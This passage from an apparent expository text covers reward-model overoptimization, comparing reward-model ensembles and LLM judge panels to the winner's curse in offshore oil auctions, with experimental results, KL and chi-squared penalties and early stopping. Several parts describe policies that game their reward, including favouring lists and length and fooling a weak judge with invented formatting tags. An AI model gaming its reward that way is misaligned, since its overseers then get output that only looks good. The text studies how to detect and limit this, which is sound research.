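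Both cautious rules also need the models to share a zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so all its scores for a prompt may be shifted by any constant. If model 1 scored every response five points lower, its ranking would be the same and the mean would still pick A, but the minimum and the variance penalty would switch to A. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

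An engineer can also average the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to get a single new reward model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified network in which a feature of the response affects the score only if two layers both use it. If one model in three has learned the feature, averaging the scores gives it a third of its full influence. Averaging the weights reduces the feature to a third of its strength in each layer, so it has a ninth of its full influence on the score.

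Suppose all three models reward accuracy and one also rewards ending with a compliment. Response D has 2 points of accuracy and a compliment worth 6 points to that one model, while response E has 3 points of accuracy and no compliment. Averaging the scores gives D 4 points and E 3, so D wins. Averaging the models' weights gives D about 2.7 points and E still 3, so E wins. If all three models rewarded compliments, D would get 8 points either way.

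### Five copies of a small reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on its preferences between responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

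They used proxies of 44 million parameters and drew up to 12,500 responses. At 12,500 draws, all three rules gave gold scores about 30% higher than the single-proxy average, and about 75% higher with flipped labels. Gold scores never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but with flipped labels they eventually declined under the mean. Few engineers would draw that many responses, and part of the gain may come from how badly single proxies do at that point.

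Ensembles were less successful in policy training. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, Coste and colleagues had to raise β to 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

They also tracked how much the five proxies differed in scoring the policy's responses. With flipped labels, the variance across proxies grew about 2.5-fold when they trained the policy on the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had apparently favoured responses that only some of the proxies overrated. Four proxies worked noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

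The experiment's design favoured ensembles. The gold model both supplied the labels and measured success, and some labels were flipped at random, so the five proxies had no shared annotator bias to learn.

### Reward models with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed also determined which part of a large collection of web text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare ensembles of five models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

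Similarly accurate reward models can make quite different errors. The accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data typically varied by about one percentage point or less, yet two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

One task was to summarize Reddit posts. Summaries selected by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose members differed in pretraining. Pooling removed about a seventh of the losses in the first case and a third in the second. The rule for combining the scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

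Policy training exposed errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. On an assistant task, the share of responses written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about half. Summaries doubled in length and overlapped twice as much with the source text. On a task that rewarded factual consistency, policies learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did not prevent any of these behaviors.

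People slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and training amplified these preferences. But lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the labels don't obviously explain why the models favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members of an ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

### Cheaper substitutes

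Scoring a response with five separate reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one. Averaging the models' weights removes the extra computation, but it works only if they all start from the same pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues therefore varied only aspects of later training, such as the learning rate and the order of the data. This requirement rules out combining models that were pretrained separately, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

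On summaries unlike the training data, averaging the weights of two reward models gave about the same accuracy as averaging their scores. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels and did slightly better on unfamiliar summaries. A policy trained against a weight average beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimization but didn't raise peak performance. The same language model supplied the training labels and judged these comparisons, so the results can't show its mistakes.

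Other substitutes share even more of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter model and found less overoptimization than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, worked better than separate scoring layers. In *Merge and Guide* (2025), merging the weights of models that predict rewards during generation worked about as well as averaging their predictions. These methods need less compute than an ensemble of separate models, but models that share most of their weights probably also make more of the same errors.

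Pooling preference data may work better than combining reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared ways to use the results of four rounds of labelling and training. Taking the mean of the models' rewards, taking the minimum, and averaging the models' weights performed similarly. Training one reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked much better, although the proxy reward models in the study had at most 160 million parameters.

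### Judges from different developers

Engineers can now build an ensemble from large language models trained by different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine such models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tasks. Three tasks asked how sentences relate in meaning, and 100 people had labelled each item in them. The fourth task was RewardBench.

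Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and calculated

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

where *k* is the number of judges. This is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise.

| Task | Effective votes out of nine | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
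| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Using the same items to pick the best of nine judges and to measure its accuracy exaggerates its advantage, as the optimizer's curse predicts. But with 1,000 items per task, chance alone is unlikely to produce the 6.5-point gap on SNLI. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy gained at most 0.2 points.

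Using models from different developers helped surprisingly little. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39 between developers and 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. Its 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel is probably more likely to outperform its best member when no member is much more accurate than the others.

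Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different developers.

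These studies used fixed questions and did not select answers for high scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested selection directly, with five judges and 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32. Selecting by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each, and using only the judge that had performed best on separate data gave 9.

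Pooling raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge, averaged across the five judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No pooling rule clearly beat the plain mean. Pooling reduced the overstatement in the winning score more clearly than it improved selection, so a more believable winning score does not imply a much better response.

Diversity also appears to help ensembles of larger reward models. In *BaseReward* (2025), making an ensemble of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models more varied raised its average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. However, these benchmarks don't measure how an ensemble performs under heavy optimization.

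### Why agreement is weak evidence

When reward models all learn from the same annotators, adding more models gives a more precise estimate of those annotators' preferences, including their biases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this, in which a growing ensemble converges on the policy that maximizes its members' shared, biased reward.

The scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If four models all give a response 8 points, the response may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 and all four may overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab proved that this ambiguity affects any calculation that uses only the models' scores, including every measure of disagreement.

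An ensemble can be less accurate when its members agree more. Suppose each of four models has an error variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the mean score has an error variance of 1, and the expected variance among the four scores is 3. If instead 3 of the 4 units of variance come from an error they all share, the mean has an error variance of 3.25, and the expected variance among the scores falls to 0.75. The variance penalty would be smaller in the second case, although the mean score is less reliable.

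Agreement among judges can be misleading. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Selecting responses by their scores probably makes agreement even less informative. For example, choosing the response with the highest minimum score filters out responses that only some models overrate, so the overrated responses that remain are overrated by all the models.

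### Measuring shared errors before paying for an ensemble

An engineer needs only two reward models to get a first estimate of how much a larger ensemble of the same kind would help.

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompts, and find out which response in each pair is better. Include many high-scoring responses, because selection will choose from those. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes settled down at about 200 labelled items.
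2. Record a 1 for each pair that a model ranks wrongly and a 0 for each pair that it ranks correctly.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' records and use it in the formula for effective votes.

With a correlation of 0.4, five models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones and twenty to 2.3. With a correlation of 0.1, five are equivalent to 3.6. Comparing responses to the same prompt also removes errors that shift all scores for that prompt by the same amount, and these errors don't affect selection.

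Mistakes in the labels can make the models' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose the engineer measures errors by subtracting a noisy quality rating from each score. If the models' errors are independent and have a variance of 1, as does the rating's error, the measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5. Five independent models would then seem equivalent to only 1.7. This may explain some of the correlation that Kohli found, since people disagreed on many of the items, but RewardBench has clearer answers and gave a similar result.

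Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to rate each response in two ways whose errors are unrelated. The engineer calculates one reward model's errors with the first rating and the other's with the second, so that the rating errors cancel on average in the covariance estimate. An answer key and a human rating might work, but two language models may not, since the scores of the two they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

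The result can help an engineer decide whether an ensemble is worth trying, but it is not a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a useful guarantee for their mathematics task would take about 100,000 pairs. The average correlation can also miss rare errors that all the models share, and best-of-*n* sampling with many draws tends to select responses where those errors occur. It is therefore worth testing the finished ensemble against its best member on separate labelled prompts, using the number of draws planned for actual use.

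### Copies and partners

A partner in a joint bid is most useful when it has information of its own. Five reward models fine-tuned on the same preferences share much of their information, like the oil companies that shared one seismic survey. Pretraining the models differently adds some independent information. New preferences from different annotators, or checks against known answers, should add more, because they can correct errors in the original labels.

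Unequal accuracy is a problem for both kinds of pooling. Shell could have lost accuracy by averaging its estimate with a weaker partner's, and several of Kohli's panels did worse than their best judge. An engineer with one clearly superior reward model may get better results by using it alone.

Combining reward models avoids the strategic difficulties of joint bidding. There are no profits to divide, no one has a reason to hide a favourable estimate, and no competitor is removed from an auction. The engineer can see every score and choose any rule for combining them. Taking the highest score, as the oil partners habitually did with their figures, would mean relying on the model that overrated a response most. Taking the lowest is more like letting one partner refuse to pay, since a single low score can block a response.

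## How quickly bidders learned

A bidder who overpays usually finds out eventually, and losing money is a good reason to bid less next time. Bidders might therefore learn the right discount by trial and error, without knowing any theory. This is more likely if they see results quickly and can survive their early losses.

### Practice in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson's students bid four times on jars of coins and paper clips without hearing the results in between, so they had no chance to learn from them. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. The average winning bid depended on a few very high bids.

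Participants in Kagel and Levin's experiments had much more help. They started with a cash balance, practised in two or three unpaid rounds, and then bid repeatedly for money. After each auction they saw every bid and the signal behind it, the object's true value, and the winner's profit. Kagel reports that in the first nine auctions of eleven sessions with newcomers, winners lost $2.57 on average, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Overbidding was widespread, with 59% of all bids so high that a bidder with the highest signal would lose money on average. About 41% of the participants eventually went bankrupt.

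| Experience | Bidders | Average profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Various | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| At least one earlier session | 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| At least one earlier session | 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Extensive | 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Extensive | 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

The size of the signal errors varied between experiments, so each profit is best compared with the equilibrium profit beside it. Experience helped, but even the most experienced bidders earned only half the equilibrium profit in groups of four and a fifth in groups of seven.

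Moderately experienced bidders made money in groups of three or four but lost it in groups of six or seven. In small groups, 19% of winning bids were high enough to lose money on average, compared with 54% in large ones. Bidders bid higher against more rivals, although the equilibrium bid hardly changes, so they had apparently learned how far to bid below their estimates in a small group without learning why.

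A clear warning didn't help newcomers either. In a later experiment, Kagel and Levin told one bidder the object's exact value and told the others, the outsiders, that this insider existed. They thought this might make the outsiders more wary. But inexperienced outsiders bid about as high as newcomers in auctions without an insider. When they won, they lost an average of $1.68 in groups of four and $3.68 in groups of seven, when signals could be off by up to $6. Outsiders who had been through at least two earlier sessions made small profits.

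Most people seem to correct for part of the overstatement. Lind and Plott noticed that bids in these experiments were closer to the equilibrium than to the bids of someone who ignores selection, although many winners lost money. A bidder who corrects only partly can still lose money, as some oil companies probably did.

### Bidders who could not lose much

Hansen and Lott (1991) objected that the high bids might have been sensible, because nobody in the experiments could lose more than their cash balance. Suppose a bidder with $4 left can buy an object that is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of $10. If the bidder had to cover the whole loss, they would break even on average. Since they can lose only $4, they make an average profit of $3.

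Limited liability matters less than the example suggests, because a higher bid also wastes money whenever a lower one would have won. Kagel and Levin simulated auctions with signal errors of up to $30 and found that a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable against rivals who bid the equilibrium amount. In their experiment, 48 of 50 bidders always had at least that much. Bidders also overbid more in large groups, whereas the objection implies more overbidding in small groups, where a higher bid does more to improve the chance of winning.

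Two other economists, Lind and Plott, changed the experiment in two ways. In one version, they ran profitable private-value auctions alongside the common-value ones, so that people always had income to cover their losses. In the other, each person owned an object of unknown value and could offer to sell it, so a mistake meant selling too cheaply, which could not bankrupt anyone. Both versions largely reproduced the earlier results.

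Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1998) topped up each bidder's balance before every auction, and bids hardly changed overall. In one subset of experienced bidders, the top-ups raised bids, although under limited liability they should have lowered them. Bidders whose balances carry over may be careful because they want to take part in later auctions. The experimenters also paid out for only a few of the topped-up auctions, so bidders may have taken them less seriously.

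Limited liability may explain some desperate bids by people nearly out of money, but not the general pattern. Kagel adds that an experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994) ruled out the thrill of winning as the cause.

### Learning or leaving

Average results can improve even when nobody learns. If half the bidders lose $5 per win and the other half earn $1, the average is a loss of $2. Once the first group goes bankrupt, the average becomes a profit of $1.

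Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, measured how much of the improvement came from bidders dropping out. They ran six-bidder auctions in two sessions about a week apart. The average result rose from a loss of $2.47 in the first session to a profit of $0.75 in the second. But 37% of the 251 participants went bankrupt in the first session, and many did not return for the second.

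To separate learning from exit, the experimenters randomly varied how easily people could go bankrupt. With the usual $10 balance, 46% went bankrupt, compared with only 20% of those who had $15 and a small lottery after each auction. The experimenters also varied the incentive to return for the second session. Under the usual terms, 40% of the participants stayed away, compared with only 4% when a $20 fee and half of the first week's earnings were held back until that session.

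Earlier studies had probably underestimated how much people learn within their first session, because the bidders with the most to learn often went bankrupt before they could improve. Women, for instance, bid worse than men at first, but those with enough cash to keep bidding had caught up by the end of the session. The studies had overestimated learning between sessions, because more able bidders were more likely to return, and this explained more of the improvement than learning did.

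Participants with below-median scores on college entrance tests still bid too high on average in the second session. Economics and business students did worse than other students in both sessions.

The winner's curse can become less common in a market when the worst bidders leave, but newcomers will repeat their mistakes. Bidders who can afford to lose money for a while are more likely to learn.

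### Builders in the laboratory

In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) tested whether construction executives, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry, would do better than students. To make the task familiar to the executives, they had bidders compete to supply an item of unknown cost, with the lowest bid winning. In this kind of auction, the winner's curse comes from underestimating the cost.

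In groups of four, the executives lost $1.01 per auction, compared with an equilibrium profit of $5.42. Economics students lost $0.37, compared with an equilibrium profit of $5.02. About two thirds of the winning bids in both groups were too low to break even on average. The executives' result was more than four standard errors below the equilibrium profit, although the loss itself is small enough to be due to chance. The executives showed little sign of learning over 24 auctions.

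The executives responded better than students to extra competition. When the group grew to seven, they bid slightly more cautiously, but not by enough. With cost estimates that could be off by $12, their average loss rose from $0.57 to $1.98. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one session with five executives, plus two students who filled out the larger group.

The executives probably weren't careless, since equilibrium bidding would have earned each of them nearly $100 in three hours and their bids followed their cost estimates. Yet they worked for successful companies, which could hardly have survived if their executives had made the same mistakes at work.

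Dyer and Kagel's *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* (1996) gives three reasons for the difference. Contractors have learned ways of evaluating projects that help them avoid bidding too low. When they still bid too low, the industry has ways to let them escape the consequences. Construction costs are also partly private. One executive asked the experimenters, "What is my overhead at this time?" A company with idle crews can do a job more cheaply than a busy one, so its low bid may not be a mistake.

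The New York State Education Department's *Capital Construction Bids* (2009) describes a state law that lets a contractor withdraw a mistaken bid on a public project without losing its deposit. The contractor must report the mistake before the award or within three days of the bid opening, whichever comes first. *Can owners hold contractors to their erroneous bids* (Loulakis and Cullinan, 2026) reports that federal courts have often let contractors out of bids they could prove were mistaken, but that state and local cases are less predictable.

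Virginia Tech's *Mistakes in Bids* explains that such relief covers only clerical mistakes, such as a wrongly added column of figures. Overestimating how fast a crew can drive piles is a mistake of judgement and doesn't count. The rules therefore don't protect against an honest underestimate of the cost, but they still help because the lowest of many bids is also the most likely to contain an arithmetic error. After a mistake of judgement, a contractor may be able to renegotiate or charge for later changes to the work, but everyone Dyer and colleagues interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money.

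Dyer and colleagues concluded that the executives relied on rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade. If so, the winner's curse should be worst in new markets and in markets where bidders come and go.

### Five decades of offshore sales

Offshore leasing began in 1954, and many of the same companies kept bidding for decades. If they had learned to bid less for tracts of the same value, their returns should have risen. Mead and colleagues found no such rise for wildcat tracts leased before 1970. Before tax, the wildcat leases sold in 1954 returned 7%, those sold in 1960 returned 15%, and those sold in 1967 returned 11%. The 110 leases in the May 1968 sale returned nothing.

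That sale was off Texas, where companies had good reason to be cautious. The leases from three earlier sales there had returned between 0% and 6%. Their five-year terms had all run out by 1968, so the companies knew which tracts had failed. Yet about nine tenths of the $640 million they spent off Texas between 1955 and 1968 went to this one sale.

Returns on drainage tracts rose from 8% for leases sold in 1959 to 21% for those sold in 1964 and 31% for those sold in December 1969. Bidders may have learned more on these tracts because nearby wells had already shown what the rock contained. But the later leases also produced more of their oil after prices rose in 1973, which would have increased returns even without learning. Returns on wildcat leases did not improve, although those leases had the same advantage.

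Flat returns don't rule out learning, since competition can erase the gains from better bidding. Hendricks and his co-authors found that most companies already allowed for the winner's curse to some extent before 1970.

Bids rose sharply after Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their warning in 1971. The average winning bid was $7.1 million in December 1970 and $14.4 million in December 1972, although the average price of US crude oil was the same in 1972 as in 1971. By March 1974, after the oil embargo, it was $23.0 million. Mead and colleagues point to other causes, including falling US production and a rule that let gas pipeline companies pass on the cost of leases and exploration. Bidders may have had good reasons to pay more, but there is no sign that the warning made the industry more cautious.

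Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010) extended the record into the 2000s in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*. The table gives their averages per lease in 1982 dollars, with oil valued at its price on the day of the sale.

| Leases sold | Winning bid ($ million) | Net return ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–72 | 9.54 | 1.60 |
| 1980–82 | 16.93 | −12.32 |
| 1983–87 | 2.73 | 6.25 |
| 1988–92 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
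| 1993–97 | 0.48 | −0.37 |

The figure for 1993–97 is probably too low, because some of those leases had not yet reached peak production.

The worst losses came almost thirty years after the first sale. Companies lost about $7 billion on the 578 leases sold in 1980–82. Before any payments to the government, these leases were worth less on average than those sold in 1983–87, yet companies bid six times as much for them. Haile and colleagues attribute the high bids largely to inflated expectations of future oil prices, which most of the industry seems to have shared.

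Bids collapsed in 1983 and stayed low. This is poor evidence of learning. Companies may have become more careful, but they could not yet see most of their losses from 1980–82, and the government changed the rules that year. Before then, it had mainly offered tracts that companies nominated, and now it offered most of the Gulf in every sale. From 1983 to 2006 it offered more than thirty times as many tracts as in the previous three decades, and the average number of bids on tracts that received any fell from 3.2 to 1.3. Bidders had also been able to infer from a nomination that at least one other company liked a tract. Without nominations, a sole bidder had less reason for confidence. Haile and colleagues also could not rule out collusion.

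The gap between the top two bids hasn't narrowed either. On tracts with at least two bids, the runner-up bid 44% less than the winner on average in 1954–79 and 48% less in 1998–2002. Walls found that since 2010 the winner has bid more than twice as much as the runner-up on average. In 2012, Statoil bid $126 million more for a single tract than it needed to win.

Such gaps are a poor measure of whether companies have learned to shade their bids, though Walls treats them as overbidding. If every company halved its bids, the percentage gap would stay the same. A wide gap mainly reflects disagreement about what a tract is worth. Surprisingly, better surveys did not reduce this disagreement. Analysing a three-dimensional seismic survey of 50 square miles cost $8 million in 1980 and less than $100,000 in 2000, and by 1996 companies used such surveys for 80% of the wells they drilled in the Gulf.

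Returns by water depth show that long experience in an area did not guarantee a profit. Between 1980 and 2002, companies made an average of $3.76 million per lease in deep water and lost $1.64 million per lease in shallow water, where they had been drilling for decades. The overpriced leases of 1980–82 explain only part of the shallow-water loss. If the 326 shallow-water leases from those years lost as much as the average lease sold then, the other 6,391 still lost an average of about $1.1 million each. Falling oil prices probably contributed, since companies would have left undrilled some tracts that had looked worthwhile when they were sold.

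### Why companies learned slowly

Bidders in the laboratory learned the true value of the object within minutes. An oil company had five years to start drilling, a limit later raised to as much as ten years in deep water. Companies with neighbouring leases often waited to see what the others would find, and some drilled only as the deadline approached. Learning the full value of a successful lease then took decades. Of the 592 leases sold in 1983–87 that ever produced oil or gas, 294 were still producing in 2006.

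Bidders never learned what was under many tracts, because nobody drilled them. Companies drilled 64% of the leases sold before 1983, but by 2007 they had drilled only 20% of those sold in 1998–2002. When a tract was drilled, companies that had lost the auction could also learn from the results, because production records are largely public. They could compare their own losing bids with what their rivals found, as Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau later did for the whole industry.

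Chance also made overbidding hard for oil companies to detect. The value of wildcat tracts varied so much that, if overbidding had wiped out the average profit of $4.3 million, a company would have needed about 360 leases for the shortfall to reach two standard errors. Shell, the most frequent winner in the 1987 study, won 164 in fifteen years. In the laboratory, by contrast, nine auctions were enough to show a statistically significant loss in seven of the eleven sessions with inexperienced bidders.

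Kagel also describes obstacles to learning inside companies. Staff often changed jobs before the results of their bids came in, so the people who saw the losses were not the ones who had made the estimates. Companies that paid geologists large salaries to estimate reserves also had to accept that the estimates were very imprecise.

The geologists could even undo a correction. A friend of Kagel's who was a geologist at a major oil company in Houston told him that the company stopped winning tracts when its bidding department started to discount estimates. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates. They could do this without obviously cheating because the data allowed a wide range of reasonable values. If the department halved every estimate and the geologists responded by adding 60%, the company would bid 80% of the original figure while its managers believed they were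 bidding 50%. If the geologists added more to the tracts they liked best, the order of the estimates would change too.

This is one person's anecdote, but the incentive is plausible. Atlantic Richfield had run into the opposite problem when several departments discounted the same estimates. In either case, managers needed a record of the original estimates to compare with what the wells produced, because they could not have found the right discount from the number of leases they won.

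An engineer who uses best-of-*n* sampling avoids most of these delays. People can label winning responses within days and can also label rejected ones, which is like drilling the tracts that nobody wanted. The reward model's scores also stay the same when the engineer starts to discount them. Policy training is harder because, after the engineer retrains the reward model, further training shifts the policy towards whatever the new model still overrates.

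## Corrections during policy training

With best-of-*n* sampling, an engineer can measure the reward model's errors once, because every later candidate comes from the same reference policy. Training changes the policy, making high-scoring responses more common, including those that score high by mistake. The earlier measurements therefore describe responses that the policy gradually stops producing.

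The invented reward model gives 1% of responses a score of 4, although their true quality is −2. Suppose training reaches the exact solution of the usual objective, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β) and rescales.

| β | Share of bad responses | Average score | True quality | Mean squared error of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
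| 2 | 6% | 0.72 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.75 | 0.25 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.61 | −1.21 | 28.9 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its mean squared error on the policy's own responses grows 80-fold.

### Low error before training is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) examines when a reward model with low error on its training data leads to a policy with low regret, the amount by which the policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. For a given distribution of training data, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

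The difference comes from rare responses. Suppose the scores are off by 0.0001 on average. The score of a response that makes up a thousandth of the training data can then be off by at most 0.1, but the score of one that makes up a billionth can be off by as much as 100,000. Most long texts are far rarer than that, so no achievable average error rules out a large mistake on one of them.

Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems remain when training penalizes movement away from the reference policy. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a billion. Its KL divergence is 20.7, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 2.1 points of reward. Switching to that policy still increases the training objective if the reward model overrates the response by more than 2.1 points. Their theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may never find such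 a response.

### The KL penalty

In practice, the training algorithm applies the KL penalty to one sampled response at a time. If the policy being trained is 100 times as likely as the reference policy to produce a response, and β is 0.1, the algorithm subtracts 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, from the proxy reward.

The penalty relies on the reward model being accurate near the reference policy, and it can fail if the model's errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues add that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

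*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the penalty for three kinds of reward. The first row of the table gives win rates against a fixed set of answers, and the other rows give accuracy on the GSM8K math problems.

| Source of reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
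|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Exact answer check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact answer check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The judge was a small language model that was given the correct answer but still gave high scores to wrong responses full of brackets and invented formatting tags. Without a penalty, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With an exact answer check, the policy had much less to exploit, and the KL penalty mainly limited its improvement. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent training recipes have dropped the KL penalty when the reward is an exact check.

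The gradient penalty in the last column discourages the policy from settling where small changes to its weights sharply change the proxy reward. This approach assumes that mistaken high scores tend to form narrow peaks. It could miss a broad error, such as a general preference for long answers, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method might even steer training towards such errors. In the reward-model experiment, the same language model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates cannot reveal that model's mistakes.

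### Stopping early

Gao and his co-authors found that the KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping sooner would. An engineer can also stop training directly:

1. Save a copy of the policy at regular intervals.
2. Have people or an answer key assess each copy's responses to prompts kept out of training.
3. Stop when true quality has clearly fallen, and keep the best copy.

The intervals have to be short. In the legal-questions run, accuracy had already dropped by step 45, so an engineer who waited until step 100 to look would have missed the best policy.

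Without true labels, an engineer needs some other bound on how wrong the proxy can be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy and true rewards as two directions and assumes the engineer knows the largest possible angle between them. Its stopping rule ends training as soon as a true reward within that angle might start to fall. In simulated decision problems, the rule prevented the decline every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. For a language model, nobody knows the angle, and estimating it would again require true labels.

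### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a penalty from a definition of reward hacking. The definition starts with a base policy, which for a language model would be the reference policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

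By this definition, a policy can be overoptimized without hacking the reward. In the table at the start of the section, the policy with β = 1 is past the peak in true quality but still better than the untrained policy, while the policy with β = 0.5 is worse than the untrained policy. The scores have a pre-training correlation of 0.84 with true quality, so they qualify as a proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive much as people do. But a policy optimized for speed blocked the highway's on-ramps, so cars already on the highway sped up while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

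Their theorem limits how much of a gain in proxy reward can be false. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). A new policy can raise the average of that unrelated part by at most its standard deviation times √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Therefore

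gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) ÷ *r*.

If *r* is 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with χ² = 1 must gain at least half a standard deviation of true reward. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem suggests maximizing

average proxy reward − λ × √χ²,

where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²). A weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty.

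The chi-squared divergence restrains rare responses much more than the KL divergence does. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 999 in the average that defines the chi-squared divergence, but only 6.9 in the one that defines the KL divergence. This is why InferenceTimePessimism, which uses a chi-squared penalty, did better than soft best-of-*n* on raw scores in the example with 1% bad responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also recommends chi-squared for training on a fixed set of preferences, because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to a new one.

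Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks, running each setting with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, with traffic and glucose results in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
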